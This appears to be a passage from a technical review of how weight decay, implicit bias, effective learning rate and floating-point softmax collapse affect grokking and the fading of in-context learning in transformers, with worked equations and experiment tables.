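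Nguyen and Reddy also varied the decay on the attention layer of the full one-layer transformer. They recorded when ICL accuracy dropped to 90% after reaching at least 99%. Stronger decay made this happen sooner. Some networks never reached 99%, since very strong decay also interferes with learning ICL, and others had not faded when training stopped. The sweep is good evidence that decay on attention speeds up fading in this network. The claim that fading requires decay rests mainly on the equation, because a network that still had ICL when training stopped might have lost it with more training.

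Separate evidence supports the additive assumption. When the context contains no match, attention copies an almost random label. This label is wrong half the time, and the loss is then about w. The IWL loss should therefore be about w/2, while the ICL loss is about e^(−w), so an ICL loss of 0.01 implies an IWL loss of about 2.3. The trained transformers followed this relation closely.

The decay settings limit what the result can show about norm pressure. The simulations of fading in the simplified model used a coefficient of 10⁻³ on w and β and one ten million times smaller, 10⁻¹⁰, on the MLP. Decay therefore penalised copying but effectively did not penalise memorising. At the learning rate of 0.01, and with the usual library convention, decay alone would need about 700 billion steps to halve an MLP weight.

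Circuit efficiency is a comparison between two solutions whose weights are penalised equally. Storing thousands of random labels probably takes much more norm than a copying rule with two numbers, so applying the same weight decay coefficient to both circuits would probably favour ICL here, as the moderate whole-network penalty did in 2023. The experiment shows that penalising only one circuit can make it lose to the other, regardless of which has the smaller norm.

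The equation may also explain why decay on the MLP layers preserved ICL in the 12-layer network. If this decay kept c₃ from falling below 0.05, w would stay at about 2.9 when λ_w = 0.001, enough for copying alone to give the right label a probability of 95%. Nguyen and Reddy caution that larger networks are harder to divide into separate circuits. The output of attention may pass through the MLP before it affects the answer, and decay on the MLP would then slow both circuits.

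### Why larger transformers lose ICL without decay

In the model, ICL cannot fade without weight decay, but the 12-layer network lost ICL without it, and the two-layer network apparently did too. This could be because the model makes the simplifying assumptions that its circuits are independent and that its attention finds a perfect match.

If circuits are independent, the MLP can memorise everything without interfering with attention, but real circuits often share parts. In the two-layer network, ICL and the strategy that replaced it needed the same first-layer heads to attend to different positions. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found such sharing in a two-layer transformer with MLPs, trained on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. Its general circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and predicts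 what followed them. Its memorising circuit identifies which training chain produced the sequence and recalls that chain's probabilities. Both use the first attention layer to look at the previous symbol, but the second layer searches for matches in the general circuit and averages over the whole sequence in the memorising circuit. When the second layer switches from matching to averaging, the general circuit stops working without weight decay having to shrink it.

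Sharing forces one circuit to fade, but, as in the four-vector model, the circuit that fits worse is the one that fades. In the Markov task, memorising fits better because recognising a familiar chain takes fewer symbols than estimating its probabilities from scratch. Gibson and colleagues therefore interpret the fading as a form of overfitting. The time from the first appearance of the general solution to clear signs of memorising grew as (7,000 − K)^(−2), where K is the number of chains. By that formula, the general solution lasts four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000.

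For labelled items, the advantage of memorising may come from imperfect matching. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, proved that copying has a minimum loss when there is a limit on how sharply attention can discriminate. If k of the L labels in the context are wrong, the cross-entropy is at least about

k/(k + (L − k)e^(2√B))

where B limits the size of the matrix that attention uses to compare items. The 12-layer experiments had eight context items, five of them with the wrong label. For those numbers the minimum is 0.18 at B = 1 and 0.00008 at B = 25. An IWL predictor has no such minimum when every item has a fixed label. Decay on attention tends to keep the comparison matrix small, which raises the minimum and gives another reason why it would not protect ICL.

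It is reasonable to ignore this minimum in Nguyen and Reddy's task because the task uses exact copies. Exact copies also made ICL last in the 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues, apparently without weight decay, so the two sets of experiments agree where their tasks are alike. I think most of the conflict comes from differences in how closely the copies match.

Further runs in the 2024 study by Chan and colleagues partly support this. With random vectors and a single context item that always had the right label, ICL persisted through millions of steps, and there was no wrong item to attend to. With drawings and two context items, one of them wrong, ICL declined but did not disappear. However, the runs differed in more than the number of wrong items. It is harder to explain why, when the drawings were very noisy, the transformer lost ICL as the training set grew, even though a network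 trained only for IWL never had a lower error than one trained only for ICL.

An imperfect match would not by itself remove the copying circuit from the additive model. Suppose attention adds w to the right label's logit on 90% of sequences and subtracts w on the other 10%. Without decay, w settles at about 2.2 when the MLP has memorised nothing and at about 1.1 when it has memorised thoroughly. It stays above zero because copying is right more often than wrong. The MLP's output has no such limit. On a new item that output is arbitrary, and it could grow large enough to outweigh the copied label. ICL accuracy would then fall to chance with the copying circuit still in place.

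In the two-layer network from 2025, by contrast, the circuit itself changed. That requires the circuits to share parts, so that the network can't keep both, and ICL to be the poorer match, so that ICL is the one replaced.

Neither feature is necessary for fading in general. Wurgaft and colleagues saw it in a one-layer transformer on the urn task, where the network never forms the usual matching circuit. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* derives it for kernel regression, a method that combines fixed features and has no competing circuits. The model keeps the simple terms that approximate the general rule, but the more complex terms it learns later outweigh them. In both cases the memorising solution fits the training data better.

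### What a uniform coefficient hides

If the whole network shares one weight decay coefficient, an experiment measures only the net effect. Decay on attention can speed up the loss of ICL while decay on the MLP slows memorisation. If the second effect is larger, ICL lasts longer, as it did in 2023 experiments with moderate penalties. If the two are about equal, setting the coefficient to zero changes little, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that decay does not affect either circuit.

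A single weight decay coefficient may not apply to the whole network. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examined OLMo language models, whose training recipe exempts the embedding layer (the table that turns words into vectors) from decay. Stronger decay lowered the total norm but increased the embedding and output layers' share of it. It also reduced the rank (the number of independent directions used) of the attention matrices. Comparing only total norms would miss both changes.

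The amount of decay that works best also varies by layer. *AlphaDecay* (2025) sets a separate strength for each module of a language model, arguing that attention and MLP modules have different requirements, and reports better predictions than with uniform decay. *Learning to Forget* (2026) found that fixed decay on only the final layer was a strong baseline when networks had to keep learning as their task changed. It notes that this option is easy to overlook because people usually decay all parameters equally.

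Varying weight decay separately on the attention and MLP layers, including zero for each, would show the two effects in one network. The exact-match version of the 12-layer task is the best place to try this because ICL showed no sign of fading there. If Nguyen and Reddy's equation carries over to larger transformers, adding decay only to the attention layers should make ICL fade again, while adding it only to the MLP layers should not.

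## Switching weight decay on and off during training

Training a network without weight decay from the first step means that decay is absent both while solutions form and afterwards, when it would shrink them. If the first solution survives, the network may have needed decay to remove it, or may never have formed a replacement. To test only whether a network keeps a solution, the experimenter has to leave decay on until the solution has formed and then switch it off.

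Most experiments that remove weight decay don't separate its effect on whether a solution forms from its effect on whether the solution persists. For example, Nanda and colleagues report that their modular addition networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation. That result doesn't show whether the rotation circuit failed to form, or formed but failed to displace memorisation.

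### Early decay in image classifiers

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto studied the timing of weight decay in image classifiers before anyone had described grokking. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019), they trained two standard networks for 200 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Switching decay off after about 100 passes did not measurably reduce test accuracy. Switching it on after 50 passes, instead of at the start, raised the test error from 5% to 7%. The weights kept changing after each switch, so the networks were not stuck.

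Networks that had weight decay only at the start of training generalised better than some that had it later, even though they ended with larger weights, so a small final norm did not explain the benefit.

However, the early windows applied much more decay than the late ones. The learning rate fell by 3% per pass, and each step of decay is proportional to it. A 50-pass window starting at pass 100 therefore shrinks the weights only about 5% as much as one starting at pass 0. Golatkar and colleagues found similar results when they changed the learning rate in steps. A constant learning rate would have given the fairest comparison, but their networks did not converge with one.

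### Equal doses at different times

In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) kept the dose of weight decay equal. The task has 16 symbols and eight operations, each a fixed, random rearrangement of the symbols. The network receives a symbol and two operations, and must apply the operations one after the other. Training covers 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of operations, and the test uses the other 19. A network can pass the test by learning the operations and how to combine them, but not by memorising each pair separately.

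Ali trained a two-layer transformer with AdamW for 20,000 steps. He or she either kept weight decay on throughout at a coefficient of 0.001 or turned it on for only 5,000 steps at 0.004, so the coefficient times the number of steps with decay on was always 20. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Steps with decay on | Coefficient | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.15 |
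| All 20,000 | 0.001 | 0.91 |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.004 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.93 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.004 | 0.74 |

Windows that started between steps 2,500 and 12,500 all gave between 0.85 and 0.93. Squeezing the same dose into 2,000 steps gave 0.10 early, 0.85 in the middle and 0.50 late. The total dose therefore does not determine which solution wins. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 for the latest 5,000-step window, but the detailed results twice give 0.735.)

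The early boundary looks very sharp. Moving the start of the window from step 0 to step 100 raised average accuracy from 0.15 to 0.61, though results varied widely between seeds, and starting at step 400 raised it to 0.93. Ali concludes that decay has no effect at the very beginning because neither solution has developed enough for decay to favour one.

The overlap between the windows makes this unlikely. A window from 0 to 5,000 and one from 400 to 5,400 share 4,600 steps, so the failing network had decay during almost all of the successful network's window. Strong decay in the first few hundred steps may instead do lasting harm. The constant-decay runs fit this explanation, since a coefficient of 0.001 from the first step worked well but 0.003 usually failed. A direct test would be to add 400 steps of strong decay at the start of a run that also has the successful middle window.

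The strength of the decay is also uncertain. The published update rule multiplies the coefficient by the learning rate of 0.003, so the full dose would shrink the weights by only about 6%, which seems too little to change the outcome so much. If the code left out the learning rate, decay at 0.004 would halve an unopposed weight about every 170 steps, which is easier to reconcile with the results.

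A middle window also worked better with SGD, giving an accuracy of 0.99, compared with 0.32 for an early window and 0.52 for constant decay. In a four-layer transformer, middle windows gave about 0.50, compared with 0.10 for early decay and 0.15 for constant decay.

These experiments mainly show which solution the networks end up with, but two of the windows also give evidence about whether a solution lasts or fades. After the window from step 5,000 to 10,000, the networks trained for another 10,000 steps without decay and still ended at 0.93, so the general solution lasted without decay. Before the latest window, the networks trained for 15,000 steps without decay and had probably memorised the training pairs. They still got most of the test answers right after decay was switched on, which suggests that decay can displace a memorised solution that formed without it. Ali did not measure whether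 the memorising circuit disappeared.

### The two-timescale theory

Ali explains the window using a simplified model with two paths. One path has a separate table for each pair of operations and can memorise the answers. The other uses two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, which all pairs share.

The shared path multiplies its matrices together, so the gradient for each is proportional to the size of the other. If the starting weights have scale γ, the shared path learns at a rate proportional to γ², so halving γ makes it take four times as long. The speed at which the tables learn does not depend on γ.

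In the middle period, the tables fit the data but the shared path is still small. Decay during this period shrinks the tables, which brings back some training error, and the shared path grows as training removes that error. According to the theory, decay before this period shrinks both paths alike, and decay after it comes too late because memorisation has left almost no error for the shared path to learn from.

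The proofs assume squared error, continuous gradient descent, fixed input vectors and weights that stay close to small starting values. They also leave out the MLP layers and replace normal attention with a linear version. Even within these limits, the theory fits the experiments poorly:

- It predicts no effect only for windows that end before memorisation is complete, which Ali puts at 200 to 500 steps. The failing window lasted until step 5,000.
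- For the γ of 0.8 in the main experiments, its formulas put the end of the useful period about 100 times as late as its start. That would be 20,000 to 50,000 steps, not the 12,000 to 15,000 that Ali gives.
- The shared path transforms each symbol in one fixed way and multiplies the result by a number that depends on the operations. It cannot produce the many different rearrangements in the task.

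The theory gives a plausible reason why timing could matter, but not a convincing explanation of these results.

Ali did not find the same pattern in modular addition with P = 67. The network grokked at about step 700 with constant decay at the best coefficient tested, but at about step 3,500 when the same coefficient was applied only between 10% and 60% of the way through the run. The wait for decay to start may account for part of the delay, and the two schedules applied different total amounts of decay. But there is no sign that a well-timed window works better than constant decay in grokking.

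### Branching a grokking run

A more direct way to separate weight decay's effect on forming solutions from its effect on keeping them is to save a checkpoint partway through training and train several copies, or branches, from it with different amounts of weight decay. All the branches then start with the same solutions.

In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) temporarily changed weight decay in 239,260 branches from 70 training runs on two parity tasks and modular addition. Each branch restored the weights, the optimizer's averages and the random state, trained with higher or lower weight decay for 500 steps, then returned to the original setting.

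The effect of these pulses depended on when they came. Early pulses had no consistent effect. Late pulses brought generalisation forward when they added decay and delayed it when they reduced decay, roughly as expected if progress towards generalisation depended only on accumulated decay. On that assumption, raising λ from 2 to 3 for 500 steps would add as much decay as 250 ordinary steps, so the network would generalise 250 steps sooner wherever the pulse came. In one run that generalised at about step 9,600, the consistent pattern began between steps 5,000 and 5,500, while test accuracy was still at chance.

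Late pulses also seemed to change when the network generalised without changing where in weight space it ended up. Lin and Wang blended the weights of each pulsed branch with those of the original run, taking each network at the point where it generalised. The blends could have a much higher test loss than either network after early pulses, but had almost no extra loss after late ones.

In the main parity task, the total weight norm stayed within about 4% of its starting value for the whole plateau, including the time when the response to decay became orderly. A threshold in the total norm therefore cannot explain that change, although the norms of individual circuits may have moved in opposite directions. These runs were also unusual, since only 105 of 1,000 had a long enough plateau and a clean enough rise to qualify. Lin and Wang used the first 30.

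Because the pulses were temporary, they cannot show whether memorisation would survive without decay. Truong and colleagues tested this more directly in their follow-up study of modular addition, setting decay to zero once training accuracy reached 99% and leaving it off. None of the three networks generalised within 30,000 steps, whereas all three with continued decay did so in roughly 2,000 to 4,000. Without decay, the norm grew and the weights turned only about 10 degrees from their direction at memorisation.

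This is good evidence that weight decay after memorisation greatly speeds up grokking. Any other pressure must have been too weak to produce grokking within about ten times the usual period, though it could still have done so later, as happened in the original division run without decay.

Even this experiment does not isolate the removal of the memorised solution. The general rotation circuit is still forming when training accuracy reaches 99%, so switching decay off then could prevent the circuit from forming fully rather than prevent the cleanup of memorisation. A second branch point, after the circuit has formed but before cleanup, would separate the two effects. If memorisation then survived only without decay, decay would be responsible for the cleanup.

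Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, tested whether a network keeps the general solution after grokking. The task was to read a sequence of brackets and report how many were open at each position. Networks trained from scratch generalised with weight decay but never without it. Xu then continued training a network that had already grokked, in separate runs at four decay strengths.

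| λ after grokking | Test accuracy | Weight norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.973 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 17.7 |
| 1.0, as before | 0.982 | 15.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.985 | 14.3 |

The network therefore needed decay to reach the general solution in the time available, but it kept that solution without decay, even as its norm rose to more than twice the value it had with decay. The solution still changed internally. Without decay, attention became less uniform, and a linear readout recovered the number of open brackets more accurately. A longer branch without decay might still end in a collapse like the one on MNIST.

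### A branch at the peak of in-context learning

No published study appears to have branched an ICL run at its peak with decay on in one copy and off in the other. The design would be simple: copy the full training state, change only the decay, and follow both copies with the ICL, CIWL and flip tests. Several pairs of branches would be necessary, because Lin and Wang's early pulses show that small changes can have erratic effects. The possible results would mean different things:

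| Decay on after the peak | Decay off after the peak | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| ICL fades | ICL survives a much longer run | Continued decay is needed for the fading |
| ICL fades | ICL fades later | Decay speeds up the fading |
| ICL fades | ICL fades at the same time | Decay after the peak makes no difference, though earlier decay may have |
| ICL survives | ICL fades | Continued decay protects ICL |

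Existing theories predict different outcomes. In Nguyen and Reddy's additive model, where decay acts mainly on attention, removing decay should stop and even reverse the fading. The copying strength, w, would grow again, but slowly. With c₃ fixed at 0.001, w would take about 18,000 units of time to rise from 0.57 to 3, roughly a thousand times as long as it takes to rise from 0 to 3 when c₃ is 1.

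If ICL fades because the replacement fits better, as in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, switching weight decay off should not stop the fading. It would be more informative to switch it off in a 12-layer network where moderate decay has preserved ICL. If ICL then faded, decay had been holding back a replacement that could still take over. If ICL persisted through a long run, the earlier decay had probably changed which solutions formed.

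In the two-layer network that Singh and colleagues studied in 2025, the branch should start before the changeover to CIWL, which begins at about 3 million training sequences and takes roughly 530,000 steps. At the learning rate of 0.00001, AdamW with λ = 1 would halve a weight with no opposing gradient in about 69,000 steps, soon enough to affect the changeover. With λ = 0.01, halving would take 6.9 million steps, so the two branches would probably look the same whatever role decay plays.

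## What else changes when weight decay is set to zero

Setting weight decay to zero does not remove all pressure towards small weights. With cross-entropy, gradient descent still favours solutions that produce large outputs from small weights. Removing weight decay also has effects that do not depend on which solution has the smaller norm. The weights grow, so each update changes them by a smaller fraction, and the logits grow, which can push the loss calculation beyond floating-point precision. The network may then keep its first solution only because learning has slowed or stopped.

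### Margins and implicit bias

Take a classifier that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. The margin of a training example is this total, with the sign flipped if the right class is the negative one, so a positive margin means a right answer. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent takes such a classifier without any penalty. After t steps the weights are

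w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the smallest-norm set of weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, while log t grows without limit. The weights therefore end up pointing in the direction of ŵ, wherever they started. The norm keeps growing, but no other direction has a larger worst-case margin per unit of norm. This is close to what Varma and colleagues call efficiency, with the output measured on the hardest example.

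The bias comes from the shape of the loss. An example with margin m has a loss of about e^(−m), so one with margin 5 contributes about 148 times as much gradient as one with margin 10. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins contribute almost all of the gradient, and training mostly increases their margins.

The theorem assumes that some choice of weights classifies the whole training set correctly, that the learning rate is below a limit that depends on the data, and that the loss falls exponentially as margins grow. Cross-entropy meets the last condition, but squared error does not.

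In the three-weight model from the first section, training with squared error and no decay stopped at (3, 1, −1). If the loss is instead e^(−s), where s is the sum of the three weights, then weights that start at (2, 0, −2) always have the form (c + 2, c, c − 2), and c grows with the logarithm of time. The differences between the weights stay the same but become small relative to c, so the direction approaches (1, 1, 1) while the norm rises.

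The weights turn toward (1, 1, 1) extremely slowly. They come within 45 degrees of it after about 44 units of time, but within 10 degrees only after about 390 billion, when the loss is below 10⁻¹². In general, Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls as 1/t, while the gap between the margin per unit of norm and its maximum falls as 1/log t. Halving that gap requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

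For these simple classifiers, training without a penalty leads to the direction of ŵ. Soudry and colleagues cite a result by Rosset and colleagues that an L2 penalty selects the same direction as its coefficient shrinks towards zero. In Varma and colleagues' circuit model, by contrast, the predicted end state changes abruptly at zero decay. This happens because the model compares only final losses and many solutions tie, although gradient descent can break such ties.

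Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep homogeneous networks. If multiplying the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L, the quantity that matters is

normalised margin = smallest margin / ‖θ‖^L

Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the normalised margin rises for the rest of training. It converges to its value at a point that meets the basic conditions for a maximum, but that point need not be the best solution overall. A network could therefore remain at a memorised solution even though a general one has a larger normalised margin.

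### How Adam changes the favoured norm

Soudry and colleagues stress that gradient descent has this bias and Adam has a different one. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that for linear classifiers, Adam favours the largest margin relative to the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest weight. The proof sets Adam's small constant ε to zero. The paper also shows that Adam approaches its preferred direction much faster than gradient descent, in a time that grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the required accuracy.

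The two norms can rank solutions in opposite ways. Suppose the weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1.5, 0, 0, 0) give the same margin. Their ordinary norms are 2 and 1.5, so gradient descent favours the second. Their largest weights are 1 and 1.5, so Adam favours the first. Adam could therefore favour a circuit that uses many small weights in cases where gradient descent favours a different one.

Which norm Adam favours is less clear for deep networks. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) shows that in a family of related optimizers, the favoured norm is the one that defines the optimizer's steps. For an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient, as Adam roughly does, this is the ℓ∞ norm. Wang and colleagues had earlier proved that Adam favours the ordinary ℓ2 norm, as gradient descent does. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, report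 the objection that this proof relies on Adam's ε, which is usually too small to matter.

Gronich and Vardi instead prove a preference for the ℓ∞ norm when the learning rate falls fast enough. *Watch Your Step* (2026) states that the rate must fall faster than t^(1/L − 1), which is 1/√t for L = 2. Neither a constant learning rate nor the inverse-square-root schedule that Singh and colleagues used for ICL in 2023 meets this condition when L is 2 or more. The theory therefore does not determine which norm most of the networks in removal experiments favour.

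### Which claim the implicit bias can rescue

Implicit bias can support the claim that training favours solutions with small weights relative to their output and that weight decay only strengthens this preference, but not the stronger claim that fading requires weight decay. A bias toward large margins could be the additional effect that Varma and colleagues proposed.

The weaker claim can still be tested, but its most obvious problem is that gradient descent's margin bias acts slowly. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that grokking with cross-entropy, gradient descent and no weight decay would take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. This bias therefore cannot explain a change that happens within a million steps, though Adam's bias might, since it works faster.

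The claim also has a limited range, because the margin theorems do not cover squared error. Carroll and colleagues saw a general solution fade under squared error with no weight decay.

A more direct test would measure each circuit's margin per unit of norm and compare the two. A rise in the whole network's normalised margin would not be enough, because Lyu and Li's theorem guarantees one under gradient descent whether or not the network changes its solution. The experimenter would also have to choose the norm beforehand, based on the optimizer, because no result could count against the account if its defenders could pick whichever norm ranks the surviving solution higher.

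For ICL, a margin bias is hard to separate from a difference in loss. In an earlier example, copying had a match strength of 2 on half the sequences and 6 on the rest, while stored associations had a strength of 4 throughout. The smallest margin is 2 for copying and 4 for stored associations, so at equal norms both the margin and the loss favour stored associations. Exact matches between the query and the context remove both advantages, so both explanations fit the experiment in which exact matches made ICL permanent. The margin theorems also fit ICL poorly, because they describe a network that has fitted a fixed dataset, while the ICL experiments supply new sequences at almost every step.

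### Larger weights and smaller effective steps

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size. If a layer's output goes straight into normalisation, doubling the layer's weights W changes nothing, because the normalisation cancels the doubling. For any positive c, the loss f then satisfies

f(cW) = f(W)

Differentiating both sides with respect to W gives

c∇f(cW) = ∇f(W), so ∇f(cW) = ∇f(W)/c

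Doubling the weights therefore halves their gradients. SGD's step is then half as long, which makes it a quarter of its former size relative to the weights. This relative size is the *effective learning rate*, and under SGD it scales as α/‖W‖². Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so its effective rate scales as α/‖W‖, and doubling the norm only halves it.

Without decay, the norm of such a layer keeps growing. Changing the length of W does not affect the loss, so the gradient g is perpendicular to W, and Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared norm after an SGD step as

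‖W − αg‖² = ‖W‖² + α²‖g‖²

Every step increases the norm of the weights, so the next step is smaller relative to them. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) describes this decline in effective learning rate as typical of networks trained without regularisation.

By a rough calculation, removing weight decay from Adam can make late updates about 45 times smaller relative to the weights. If noisy gradients move each of C weights by about α per step, the whole step has length α√C. With AdamW, the norm settles at about √(αC/2λ), so each step is √(2αλ) of the norm, or 4.5% for α = 0.001 and λ = 1. Without decay, steps in random perpendicular directions give a norm of about α√(Cn) after n steps, once the growth is much larger than the starting weights. Each step is then 1/√n of the norm, or 0.1% after a million steps.

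The length of W doesn't affect what this layer computes, so a smaller norm there doesn't benefit either solution. Removing decay could still delay the switch between them by a large factor, because it can lower the effective learning rate. Slower grokking without decay is therefore weak evidence for norm pressure. The fading of ICL without decay is harder to attribute to this side effect, because smaller effective steps should make the first solution last longer.

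### A test of the effective learning rate

In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effective learning rate, rather than the norm, controls grokking. They trained a transformer with one attention block on 20% of the addition table modulo 117, using Adam for a million steps. They varied the learning rate and the weight decay, once with the norm free to change and once with periodic rescaling that kept it roughly constant.

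When the norm was free to change, networks needed strong decay to generalise quickly in every run, although a higher learning rate could make up for weaker decay. With rescaling, they consistently generalised quickly across random seeds. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the effective learning rate matters, rather than the norm itself.

The sweep shows that the norm need not fall below its starting value. But rescaling keeps the norm low and the effective rate high, so the norm account could explain the result equally well. These networks also had no normalisation layers, so the effective-rate formula is only approximate for them. When Lyle and colleagues added such layers, the rescaled networks failed to generalise until the researchers also applied decay to the layers' scale parameters.

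Their second experiment separates the two explanations better. They kept the weights at a constant norm, trained at a learning rate too low for grokking, and then raised it. Raising it to 0.01 produced grokking even after several hundred thousand steps, but raising it to 0.001 did not. Because the norm stayed constant, a change in norm cannot have triggered the grokking. They also found that in image classifiers, updates of similar size changed the learned features less when the norm was free to grow.

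The effective learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, held the norm at different levels in networks without normalisation. When the norm differed by about a third, the time to generalise changed about 19-fold. That difference in norm changes Adam's effective learning rate by only about a third, and varying the learning rate itself changed the time about twofold.

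### Rounding errors that stop learning

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. In float32, the usual format for training, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves exactly 1. This rounding affects the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all of them.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) showed in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that this rounding can stop grokking. Once the right label's logit exceeds the others by about 16, the other terms are too small to change the softmax sum. The computed probability of the right label is then exactly 1, and the example's loss is 0. The gradient for the right label's logit is also 0, so the example no longer pushes that logit up, although each wrong label still has a tiny gradient. They call this *softmax collapse*.

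In the three-weight example with the e^(−s) loss, the weights are still about 17 degrees from (1, 1, 1) when the sum s reaches 16. If we treat s as the logit of the right label, float32 training would stop there, before the weights reached the direction that the margin theorem predicts.

Networks reach this point because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the logits grow, even when every answer is right. The easiest way to enlarge the logits is to scale up the existing weights. Prieto and colleagues found that after the network had fitted its data, the updates increasingly pointed along the existing weights, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers. Weight decay pushes the weights in exactly the opposite direction, so it prevents softmax collapse whether or not it also favours one circuit over another.

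The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, varying the share of the addition table used for training and the precision of the softmax. With larger shares, the networks began to generalise but stopped when collapse set in. Collapse came earlier in float32 than in float64, which has more than twice as many digits. With 40% of the table, collapse came before any progress on the test entries, and float64 did not help enough. In another run, the researchers manually set the gradient for the right labels to zero while a network was generalising, and its progress stopped similarly.

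Collapse also depends on how easy memorisation is. Giving each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own symbol made the table harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together without any weight decay.

### What the numerical fixes achieved

The first fix, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

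With this change, networks grokked without weight decay on three standard tasks, including modular addition and sparse parity, and their norms rose substantially as they generalised. On modular addition, the output weights concentrated on a few frequencies, much as they do in networks trained with decay. This is good evidence that the general solution can form without the norm falling.

The StableMax result is weaker evidence that rounding was the only obstacle, because StableMax also changes the loss. For two labels with logits of 8 and −8, softmax gives the wrong label a probability of about 0.0000001, while StableMax gives it 1.2%. Learning therefore continues at a useful speed with StableMax when it would have almost stopped with softmax, even with perfect arithmetic. The new loss also lacks the exponential tail that the margin theorem requires. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs,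 StableMax lowered accuracy from 69.3% to 65.9%, so it does more than fix rounding errors.

The second fix, ⊥Grad, keeps the original loss and removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights:

θ ← θ − α(g − ((θ·g)/(θ·θ))θ)

The step that remains under ⊥Grad can change the direction of the weights but not simply scale them up. Without weight decay, networks trained this way generalised almost as soon as they fitted the training data. One version reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, and in a separate comparison ⊥Grad was faster than the best weight decay setting. Nothing in this rule shrinks the weights, so shrinkage is not necessary for fast generalisation. However, ⊥Grad does stop most of the norm's growth, which also keeps the effective learning rate high, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

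With plain gradient descent, an update can also be so small that adding it to a weight leaves the weight unchanged. For a weight of 0.1 in float32, this happens to updates below about four billionths. Prieto and colleagues saw the share of lost updates rise during training, and these lost updates prevented them from demonstrating grokking with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. Adam mostly avoids the problem because it enlarges small gradients.

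*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) also distinguishes collapse through lost additions from collapse through underflow, where a number is too small for the format to store. In float32, underflow requires a logit gap of about 100, and the gradients for the wrong labels then disappear too.

A memorised solution may survive without weight decay because floating-point rounding has stopped the weights from changing. Experimenters should check how many training examples have a loss of exactly zero before treating survival as support for norm pressure.

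### Slingshots

Adam can restart learning after such a stop, though training becomes unstable. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with Adam and no decay. It fitted the training data by about step 300, but its test accuracy began to improve only after 100,000 steps. During that gap, the last layer's norm alternated between rapid growth and plateaus. At the end of each growth phase, the training loss spiked and the network's internal features, which had barely moved during the growth, changed quickly. The researchers call this cycle a *slingshot*.

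Without weight decay, grokking almost always came with slingshots. In one set of runs, both appeared in all 18 combinations of operation and share of the data used for training. With SGD and momentum, neither appeared in 1.5 million steps at any of three learning rates. Raising Adam's constant ε made slingshots rarer and grokking later, and at ε = 10⁻⁵ neither appeared within 500,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues traced the spikes to rounding, whereas Thilak and colleagues had suspected that the loss surface became too sharply curved for Adam. Normally, the gradients for all labels add up to zero. After softmax collapse, the gradient for the right label is missing, so the sum is no longer zero and the average of the output weights drifts. This drift and the average of the features reinforce each other, and both grow exponentially.

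Eventually the growth narrows the logit gap for some examples to less than 16, and their gradients reappear. Adam has meanwhile adapted to extremely small gradients, so it takes a very large step. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, typical updates in the output layer jumped from about 0.00001 to 0.0004, and the network's predictions became almost random.

Two interventions support this explanation. Calculating only the loss in float64 removed the spikes, and so did forcing the gradients to add up to zero. In modular division, test accuracy rose at each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. Power and colleagues' division run without decay had a similar set-up, so slingshots may have helped it generalise.

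Slingshots challenge the norm account because they change the solution late in training without any penalty on the weights. But Thilak and colleagues found that weight decay, or normalising the last layer and its inputs, could produce similar generalisation without clear slingshots. They concede that preventing uncontrolled norm growth may matter most, in which case slingshots would help partly by halting that growth.

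The test with ε does not settle whether the spikes themselves cause grokking. Liu and colleagues measured an average gradient of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ before a spike. For gradients of that size, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ makes Adam's steps about 770 times smaller. That alone might stop learning. Prieto and colleagues found runs in which a large ε ended learning before softmax collapse. They also note that Nanda and colleagues had shown grokking without slingshots.

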